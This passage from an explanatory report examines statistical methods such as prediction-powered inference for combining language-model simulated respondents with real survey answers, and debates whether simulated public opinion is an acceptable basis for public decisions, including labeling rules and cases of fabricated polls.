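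This is a strong argument against publishing simulated results as findings about people. But a company choosing a tea can accept more risk, and the simulation's past errors are some guide to its future ones. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) uses past errors to calculate a margin of error. Suppose the company has simulated 40 past teas and surveyed people about the same teas, and the two results differed by at most 12 points for 36 of them. If the simulation now gives a new tea 58 percent, the company can report a range of 46 to 70 percent with roughly 90 percent confidence. A random survey of about 45 people would give an equally narrow range.

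Tan and Zrnic tested this on Americans' ratings of parties and social groups, using the previous wave of the same survey to measure the errors. Intervals that treated the simulated answers as real were far too narrow and missed the true values. Intervals widened to account for the measured errors contained the true values about as often as intended. The method requires the new question to be like a random draw from the same pool as the old ones, which is plausible for a repeated survey but less so for a company's first canned coffee.

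### Measuring the error and subtracting it

The second approach measures the error on the question at hand. Its best-known form is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Survey statisticians had used similar corrections for decades.

Suppose the tea company has profiles of 100,000 adults and can afford to survey 500 people, chosen at random from the same population.

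1. The model predicts an answer for each of the 100,000 profiles. On average, it gives tea A 58 percent.
2. The company surveys the 500 people, and 55 percent prefer A.
3. The model predicts answers for the same 500 people without seeing what they said. It gives A 60 percent, which is 5 points too high.
4. The company subtracts 5 from 58 and gets 53 percent.

As a formula, this is

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

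where f(x) is the prediction for a person with profile x, and y is a real answer. The first sum covers the N profiles in the large sample, and the second covers the n people in the survey.

A model that overestimates the preference for tea A can't bias the estimate. If every prediction were 20 points higher, the averages would be 78 and 80 percent, the correction would be −25 points, and the estimate would still be 53 percent.

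Although 55 percent of the people surveyed preferred A, the corrected estimate is 53 percent. The same calculation can be written as 55 − (60 − 58) = 53, which subtracts the gap between the model's prediction for these 500 people (60 percent) and its prediction for the public (58 percent). That gap suggests that the random draw happened to include a few too many fans of green tea. The simulation is useful only for detecting such chance differences between the sample and the public.

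The method depends on two main assumptions. The surveyed people and the large sample must represent the same population, after weighting if necessary. The model must also make its predictions without using the survey answers. If the company trained the model on the 500 answers, its errors would be smaller for those people than for everyone else, and the correction would be too small.

### How much it saves

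With a very large number of predictions, nearly all the sampling error comes from the differences between real and predicted answers, y − f(x). The correction helps if these differences vary less than the real answers do. When the predictions are poor, the differences can vary more. If real and predicted answers have the same spread and a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the differences is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6 times that of the real answers. The corrected estimate from 500 people would then be only as precise as a plain average of about 313 people's answers, so the company would do better to average its 500 real answers and ignore the simulation.

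A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the predictions a weight λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = human average − λ × (average prediction for the people surveyed − average prediction for the large sample)

With λ = 0.5, the tea estimate would be 55 − 0.5 × 2 = 54 percent. The best weight is the covariance of real and predicted answers divided by the variance of the predictions, if that falls between 0 and 1. With this weight and unlimited predictions, n human answers are worth

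n / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between real and predicted answers across people.

| Correlation | What 500 people are worth | Interviews saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 521 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 549 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 667 | 167 |
| 0.7 | 980 | 480 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 | 2,132 |

The average correlation for the Columbia digital twins was 0.20. At $5 per human answer, that correlation would save the company about $100 on a $2,500 survey.

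Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, point out that a model can predict the same, roughly correct value for everyone and still provide no useful correction. If the model gives every adult a 54 percent chance of preferring A, its average is 54 percent in both samples. The difference between those two averages is zero, so the estimate is just the human average. But a model that is 20 points too high for everyone and ranks people well would save a lot of interviews.

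Making simulated answers look more like real survey responses can also reduce the information they add to a human sample. Suppose a model's stated probabilities are accurate and have a correlation of 0.5 with real answers. If the model instead picks one option for each person at random, using the same probabilities, the correlation falls to 0.5² = 0.25. The 500 people then give an estimate as precise as 533 people would without simulated answers, instead of 667.

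### Results on real surveys

So far, language models have provided small savings. David Broska and colleagues, in a study described by Hullman and colleagues, combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, which they call a mixed-subjects design. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used 100 people's answers to correct simulations of a dietary survey and two opinion questions. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) covered 83 questions from two large American surveys. Ye and Yoganarasimhan used the Columbia twins and a political survey.

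| Test | Increase in effective sample size |
|---|---|
| Broska and colleagues, moral dilemmas | up to 13% |
| Krsteski and colleagues, diet and opinions | 1–14% |
| Wei and Zhu, health | 2.6% (best language model) |
| Wei and Zhu, opinions | 2.8% (best language model) |
| Ye and Yoganarasimhan, Columbia twins | about 3.7% |
| Ye and Yoganarasimhan, political survey | about 1.5% |

Krsteski and colleagues tested four ways of simulating answers, which had average errors of 35 to 86 percent of the true value without correction. The weighted correction reduced these to about 3 to 5 percent. But the average weight on the predictions was only 0.05 to 0.30, so the corrected estimates relied mainly on the human answers. The same 100 people with no simulation would have been nearly as accurate. Without the weight, the correction made the estimates less precise, and 100 people gave only as much precision,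 on average, as 57 to 68 people would have given with no simulation.

People with the same profile often behave very differently, which limits what any model can predict from demographics. Gligorić, a coauthor of the study, gives the example of White women in their late sixties who weigh 60 to 70 kilograms and follow no special diet. Their intake on a given day ranged from about 500 to 2,500 calories.

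In Wei and Zhu's study, conventional statistical models did better than language models when there were past answers to learn from. Statistical models trained on earlier waves of the same surveys increased the effective sample size by 12.2 percent for health and 7.5 percent for opinions. But for self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at 0.44 with people's answers, about as well as those of a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers. A language model is therefore most useful for a new question with no past answers. The gains tended to be smaller for relationships, such as the effect of education on an opinion, than for averages.

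Ye and Yoganarasimhan reduced error further with the same number of human answers by asking more people the questions where the simulation helps least. Their rule makes the number of people per question proportional to √A, where A is the variance that remains after the correction. If A is 0.09 for one question and 0.25 for another, the square roots are 0.3 and 0.5, so 1,000 answers split into 375 and 625. They predicted A for new questions from their wording, using older surveys. This raised the total reduction in squared error from 3.6 to 11.4 percent for the twins and from 1.5 to 10.5 percent for the political survey.

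Much of that extra gain may not require simulated respondents. For 26 of the 68 twin questions and 40 of the 133 political ones, the best weight on the predictions was zero. For those questions, A is the variance of the human answers, and survey designers have long known to ask more people the questions whose answers vary most.

### Training the model or correcting it

A company with 1,000 human answers could also use some of them to fine-tune the model, which might raise the correlation. It can't simply reuse those answers for the correction, so it has to divide the 1,000 between fine-tuning and correction. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) argues for doing some of both, because each extra answer helps less than the one before in either use.

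Krsteski and colleagues tried several ways of dividing 1,000 answers from the dietary survey between fine-tuning and the correction. The error was smallest when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction. Using 800 for fine-tuning gave the largest gain in precision, but that result was very uncertain. They recommend keeping most of the answers for the correction. A company that has an earlier wave of the survey can fine-tune on the old answers and keep all the new ones for the correction.

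Another option is to put real survey results in the prompt. Bang and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 the results of some questions from a weekly poll and had it predict others. Without any results, the model's predictions were as informative as 31 respondents. With results from three other questions, they were as informative as 39 respondents, and with results from half the survey, about 51. Combining the model's predictions with those of twelve other models added the equivalent of only 1.5 respondents.

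A company can also count a simulation as extra respondents. If past surveys suggest the simulation is as informative as 23 people, the company can combine it with 50 real answers using weights of 23 and 50, and the result will be as informative as 73 people on average. With a correlation of 0.2 between simulated and real answers, prediction-powered inference would make the same 50 people worth only 52. But pooling relies on the simulation's past record. If the simulation is off by 20 points this time, it biases the estimate by about 6 points (20 × 23/73), and the method does not remove that bias.

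With pooling, asking a few people every question worked better than leaving some questions to the model. Fifty interviews per question plus Claude's predictions were equivalent to 81 respondents. Asking 100 people half of the questions, and giving Claude their answers to help it predict the rest, was equivalent to 72.

### Correcting an experiment

In an experiment, the correction has to apply to the difference between groups. Van Loon and Kanopka derive several estimators for this difference, all unbiased under their assumptions even when the model's predictions are wrong. The most useful estimators use the model's predictions of how each person would respond to both versions.

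Suppose the tax office surveys 1,000 taxpayers, half of whom see the line about neighbors, and has profiles of 10,000 others. For the 10,000, the model predicts that the line would raise promised payments by an average of 9 points. Among the people surveyed, 62 percent of those who saw the line promised to pay, but the model had predicted 74 percent. For those who didn't see it, the figures were 57 and 64 percent. The corrected effect is

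9 + (62 − 74) − (57 − 64) = 4 points

The raw difference was 5 points. The estimate is lower because the model predicted that the people who saw the line would be slightly more willing to pay even without seeing it.

Predicting both responses helps because errors shared by both letters mostly cancel out, as with the overly conscientious taxpayers. *Comparing Estimators Under Different Data-Generating Processes* (2026), a guide to van Loon and Kanopka's software, tests this on artificial data with 200 human participants. The table converts its results into the number of participants needed for the same precision without predictions.

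| Predictions | No weight | One weight | One weight, both responses predicted | Separate weights, both responses predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 78 | 199 | 199 | 197 |
| Good for one letter, poor for the other | 175 | 259 | 276 | 318 |
| Errors shared by both letters | 155 | 320 | 449 | 444 |

The weights almost completely protect against useless predictions. The large gains are less realistic, because the artificial predictions in the last row correlate at about 0.75 with people's answers, far higher than in most real tests.

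Even with such good predictions, human answers remain the main expense. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), van Loon and Kanopka work out how to spend $5,000 when a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs 1 cent. The best plan uses 970 people and predictions for 7,500 others, so 97 percent of the money goes to human answers.

A researcher with several estimators available could run them all and report whichever result looked best, so the researcher needs to choose the estimator before seeing the results. When the same guide applies all seven estimators in the software to one artificial dataset with a true effect of 0.30, the estimates range from 0.15 to 0.50, and only some of the 95 percent intervals exclude zero.

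Simulation can be redundant when people's past behavior is known. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) reports that on one technology platform, predictions from users' earlier activity added little beyond the earlier value of the outcome. A tax office that knows who paid late last year may also gain little from simulating taxpayers.

### What the correction can't fix

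The overall correction can be useless for a subgroup. If the simulation's errors for the under-30s and for everyone else cancel out in the overall result, the correction changes nothing and the company's estimate for the under-30s is still wrong. When Krsteski and colleagues applied a single correction to the whole dietary survey, the error fell for six of seven subgroups but rose for women, from 4.6 to 7.3 percent.

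The company could calculate a separate correction for the under-30s, but only about 100 of its 500 respondents would be that young. If the correlation between simulated and real answers were 0.2, the corrected estimate would be as precise as one from 104 respondents without simulation. Wei and Zhu warn that in still smaller groups the correction becomes unstable and the usual confidence intervals become unreliable.

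Bang and colleagues found a more promising use of the overall result. Suppose 54 percent of all adults prefer tea A in a real survey, while a model predicts 60 percent for all adults and 51 percent for the under-30s. The company can subtract the predicted 9-point gap from the real figure, which gives 45 percent for the under-30s. Across twenty groups in the weekly polls, this adjustment made Claude Fable 5.2's predictions worth as much as answers from 116 members of a group, up from 27. Putting the overall result in the prompt raised that number to 163. These are averages over many questions, mostly about American politics, so they don't guarantee an accurate result for any one group.

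The correction also can't repair a biased human sample. If people who like tea A are more likely to answer the survey, and their profiles don't reveal this, the corrected estimate of tea A's support will be too high. Wei and Zhu note that the method doesn't fix nonresponse by itself, which matters now that so few people answer pollsters.

An old correction also doesn't account for changes in opinion. Suppose the company reuses its 5-point correction six months later, after a rival's green tea has won over many of its customers. If the model's predictions haven't changed, the company will get 53 percent again, whatever people now think. If the developer has updated the model, the old correction may not fit the new predictions.

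The correction applies only to the options that people saw. If the company surveys people about five teas and simulates 95 others, it knows the model's average error for the five but not for the rest. Tan and Zrnic's wider intervals could cover a tea chosen at random from the 95, if the company has enough similar teas in its records. They don't reliably cover the tea with the highest simulated score, because of the winner's curse. To correct that score, the company has to ask people about that tea.

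## Is a simulated public an acceptable basis for public decisions?

A government can reasonably use simulated people to prepare a decision, for example to find confusing sentences in a draft notice or to predict how many people will use a new service. But even with better models, it can't use them to show that the public supports the decision or has had a say in it.

Suppose the accuracy problems were solved, and the town considering a higher property tax had a simulation that always came within a point of a survey of its residents. The council could save money by no longer surveying them. Would the residents lose anything?

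### Being heard

Courtney Kennedy, who oversees survey methods at Pew Research Center, argues in the center's *Q&A* that polls "give the public a voice" by showing leaders what hardships people face and what they want the government to do. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), a policy statement from a website that averages polls, makes a similar argument, citing the political scientist Sidney Verba, who held that polls give everyone an equal chance to take part, as democracy is supposed to.

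But a national poll of 1,000 people reaches only about one American adult in 270,000, and everyone else depends on someone similar having answered. Verba's version of the argument still holds, because it requires only an equal chance of being asked, and a simulation gives nobody any chance. However, so few people agree to be interviewed that the chance is equal mostly in theory.

Kennedy's point about hardships is partly about information, which an accurate simulation would also provide. But it couldn't provide a resident who can act on an answer. A real resident can tell the council that it is asking the wrong question, change their mind at a meeting and persuade three neighbors to do the same, or complain a year later that the council ignored them. The council has obligations to that resident that it doesn't have to a model, even if the model writes the same complaint.

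How much it matters that real people take part depends on the purpose. Even a perfect forecast could not replace an election, because the votes give the winner the right to govern. A formal consultation on a tax is fairly close to an election in this respect. But taxpayers lose very little if the tax office never asks them which of two reminder letters they prefer. Opinion polls fall in between.

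The council would also have to keep surveying some people, because only new surveys can show whether the simulation is still accurate. Nate Silver similarly argues in Silver Bulletin that a model might estimate what a young Black Trump voter would say, but if opinion in that group shifts, a campaign will find out only by reaching those voters. He would therefore spend more on reaching them, since cheaper statistical inference makes original data comparatively more valuable.

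### When the alternative is a bad survey or none

The best argument for simulation is that a good survey often isn't available. In *All polls are models now*, Morris (2026), who also coauthored Verasight's studies, declares traditional polling dead and wants pollsters to be more open about their errors. In September 2026, Chris Pappas won New Hampshire's Democratic Senate primary by 32 points, although one university poll had put his lead at 13.

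Online panels that anyone can join also have some respondents that are already software. Kennedy calculates that someone running five bot accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey, could earn $30,000 a month. A few bots can change a poll's result. If candidate A leads by 505 to 495, adding eleven fake supporters of B puts B ahead. *AI Bots Can Manipulate Online Polls, New Research Shows*, published in Campaigns & Elections, reports Westwood's finding that 10 to 52 fake respondents could have changed the leader in polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign.

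The problem of bots answering surveys is a better argument against cheap panels than for simulations. Pew picks home addresses at random and invites people by mail, so a panelist who used AI to answer would earn only about $22 a month. Such surveys are expensive, and Pew has an interest in recommending them. But a simulation built on answers from a cheap panel may learn from the same bots.

Simulation could also cover groups that surveys seldom reach. *Using AI for Political Polling*, an essay that Harvard's Ash Center also published, gives the example of married men of retirement age in rural Illinois who have no degree and lost a job in the last recession. But the groups that cost most to reach are probably also the ones that models simulate worst, according to *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report by Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) for the American Association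 for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR).

Simulation is easiest to defend for drafts that nobody would otherwise test. A small town may have one employee to write property tax notices and no budget for research. If simulated residents misread the deadline, the employee can fix the sentence, and if real residents would have understood it, only a few minutes are wasted. The danger is that the council then skips a public meeting it would have held, because it has already "tested" the proposal.

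### Measurement and forecast

The computer scientist Ben Recht's distinction between measurement and forecasting settles part of this dispute. A measurement has to be tied to something real and quantifiable, while a forecast predicts something that hasn't happened yet. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) sees nothing wrong with forecasting an election without talking to anyone, as some experts already do from economic growth, presidential approval and whether the incumbent is running. He is skeptical of simulated samples in general but considers language models excellent at prediction.

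*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) tried simulated voters in forecasting the 2026 midterms. On this view, that was not improper, because the forecast can be judged by the election result. A simulated estimate of how many people support a tax today can be checked only against a survey.

Ordinary polls also rely on models, which makes them harder to distinguish from simulations. Pollsters weight their samples and guess who will vote, and Recht suspects that some could drop the interviews and still predict elections well. But if people changed their minds and nothing else changed, a weighted poll would reflect the change because it includes their new answers, while a simulation would not until someone gave it new data. AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* compares such a simulation to a thermometer that estimates a patient's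 temperature by consulting an AI model, which nobody would trust.

The test also distinguishes between methods that combine human and simulated answers. Silver Bulletin reports that in March 2026 the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to a sample of 373 people. If all the answers counted equally and real opinion moved by 10 points while the agents' answers stayed the same, the published figure would move by only 7.7 points (10 × 373/487). Prediction-powered inference still measures public opinion, even though it uses a language model. It would register the full 10 points because it uses the simulated answers only to adjust for who happened to be in the sample.

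FiftyPlusOne goes further and excludes any poll that blends interviews with model-generated respondents. That is sensible for a site that can't inspect every pollster's method. Polling averages work partly because different pollsters make different mistakes, and simulations are likely to make the same ones.

Recht's distinction is less useful for judging whether people have had their say. A town could measure opinion very accurately by reading its residents' private messages. The result would change whenever they changed their minds, but the town would not have asked anyone. Governments do rightly base many decisions on forecasts, such as how many passengers a bus route will carry, but it is a mistake to present a forecast of opinion as the public's answer.

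### Rules for political parties

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed rules for when a party may use simulated focus groups. The first criterion is the group's purpose. If the party wants to see how voters work out their views together, it needs real people, because models tend to agree too readily, drift from their assigned characters and suppress minority views. If it only wants to compare messages, whether simulation is acceptable depends on how much damage a wrong result could do.

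| Purpose | What depends on the result | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing how voters form views together | Anything | A human group, with AI only assisting |
| Comparing messages | Internal ideas | Invented personas or personas based on data |
| Comparing messages | Limited, reversible choices | Personas based on data, ideally calibrated with people |
| Comparing messages | Paid advertising or targeting | Calibration with people, then a live test before release |

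Novelli and colleagues also warn of "results shopping", in which a party faction reruns a simulation until it gets the result it wants. A faction could do the same with human focus groups, but each attempt would take weeks. For similar reasons, they want one team to commission a simulation and another to interpret it. They also expect that if parties stop running live focus groups, they will lose skills such as telling polite agreement from real support.

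The paper's rules would ban three uses outright: designing attacks by simulating another party's voters, discouraging targeted groups from voting, and refining disinformation. The last two bans are easy to accept. The first is stricter than the usual practice with real people, since campaigns routinely test criticism of their opponents on voters. The paper supports its rules with earlier research and an invented campaign, but doesn't test whether parties that follow them make better decisions.

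Little is known about whether campaigns used simulated voters in 2026. In April the Democratic pollster John Hagner told Silver Bulletin that if any campaign was using them, people were "keeping it incredibly quiet", though Republicans may have been keener. Some campaigns did use AI to talk with real voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes automated text conversations meant to hear from more voters than before, and sometimes to persuade them.

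### Could simulated polls feed on themselves?

Published simulations could change the public opinion they are meant to describe. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, worries in Karpas's interview that leaders will ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public. FiftyPlusOne describes a second feedback loop, in which simulations learn from polls that are themselves partly simulated, until they no longer reflect real opinion.

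A simple model shows when the second loop would be serious. Suppose real polls are exactly right, and each simulated poll copies last month's polling average and adds a fixed bias. Then

new error = share of simulated polls × (old error + bias)

The table shows what happens after real opinion suddenly shifts by 10 points, and what a 3-point bias does in the long run.

| Share of simulated polls | Error six months after the shift, with no bias | Lasting error from a 3-point bias |
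|---|---|---|
| 30% | under 0.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 50% | 0.2 points | 3 points |
| 80% | 2.6 points | 12 points |

As long as real polls are common, the polling average soon catches up with changes in public opinion, so bias in the simulated polls is a greater danger than delay. Suppose 80 percent of polls are simulated, and each copies the current average but adds a 3-point bias in the same direction. The average would eventually be wrong by 12 points, because each new simulated poll adds the bias to an average that already contains it. If the simulated polls didn't copy the average, the same bias would cause an error of 2.4 points.

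Researchers have observed parts of such a loop but not the whole. When a news brief included an estimate of national opinion, Morris and colleagues' simulated respondents moved toward it. In October 2026, the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated most of its data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026), which monitored seven AI platforms across 63 races, reports that by then the firm's numbers had reached several polling averages and the platforms' answers about 15 midterm races. The firm may not have used a language model to invent the numbers, but a simulated poll could spread in the same way.

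There is less evidence that simulated polls affect the public. In August, Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass shared a poll that put her about 12 points ahead, and the firm behind it then admitted that it was fake. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that on one betting market the price of a Bass win rose from about 63 to 65 cents within fifteen minutes of the poll's release. The rise shows that a few traders reacted but not that any voter did, and there is still no documented case of a simulated poll changing public opinion.

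### Labels

Simulated opinion has already entered a policy debate without a clear label. In March 2026, the organization Heartland Forward published Aaru's simulation of American views on maternal health. *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reports 79.2 percent support for paid maternity leave and 75.7 percent support for extended Medicaid coverage after birth. It explains that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals, but it calls the result a poll.

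Axios then reported some of the findings as the views of real people. Tangermann recounts in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* that Axios later added a note saying Aaru is "an AI simulation research firm". Weatherby and Recht call the findings "made up" in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*. That is a little harsh, since a prediction can be right, but a legislator who read the original story couldn't have known the findings were predictions.

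Two months later, Rothschild and colleagues set out what AAPOR's code now requires. Researchers who use AI to interview people, simulate respondents or analyze data must disclose:

- which of these tasks the AI did, with a short description
- whether and how people checked its work
- how many humans answered

Simulated respondents must not be called "participants", and AI-generated data must not be described with words such as "poll" and "survey". The template notice for a simulated study states that "a margin of error cannot be produced from synthetic responses". Yet it opens by stating that the results are based on 500 synthetic responses, and a hurried reader could easily mistake that number for a sample size.

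The task force urges journals to require a fuller list, which adds the model's version, the prompts, the settings and any known biases. But the rules are for people who conduct surveys, and they don't bind the companies that sell simulations.

General laws on labeling AI content are a poor fit for simulated survey results. Starling Lab's *Data Integrity in the AI Era* (2026) lists Chinese rules, in force since September 2025, that require labels on AI-generated text as well as images, and a European requirement for machine-readable marks that was due to take effect in August 2026. A mark on Aaru's output would be lost when a journalist typed "79.2 percent" into an article. A proposed US federal law would cover audio, video and images and leave text for further study, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images*. The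 Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB2996* (2026) concerns political advertisements.

Fabricated polls have drawn a quicker response. After Wedgewood admitted fabricating data, AAPOR (2026) condemned the practice, and the Federal Communications Commission warned broadcasters against airing fake polls (Chastain, 2026, *FCC Warns Broadcasters Against Airing Fake Polls After Pollster Admits Fabricating Data*). A simulation isn't a fabrication if its publisher describes it honestly, but passing it off as interviews misleads readers in much the same way as a fabricated poll.

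Editors and poll aggregators do most of the checking. The Associated Press examines a poll's transparency and methods before writing about it. The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne both left out the fake Los Angeles poll because the firm behind it hadn't provided basic information about itself. Both later included Wedgewood's polls, until FiftyPlusOne examined the firm's raw data and asked it for an explanation. Asking a pollster for the individual answers is therefore a better check than reading its description of its methods, though a language model can produce plausible ones.
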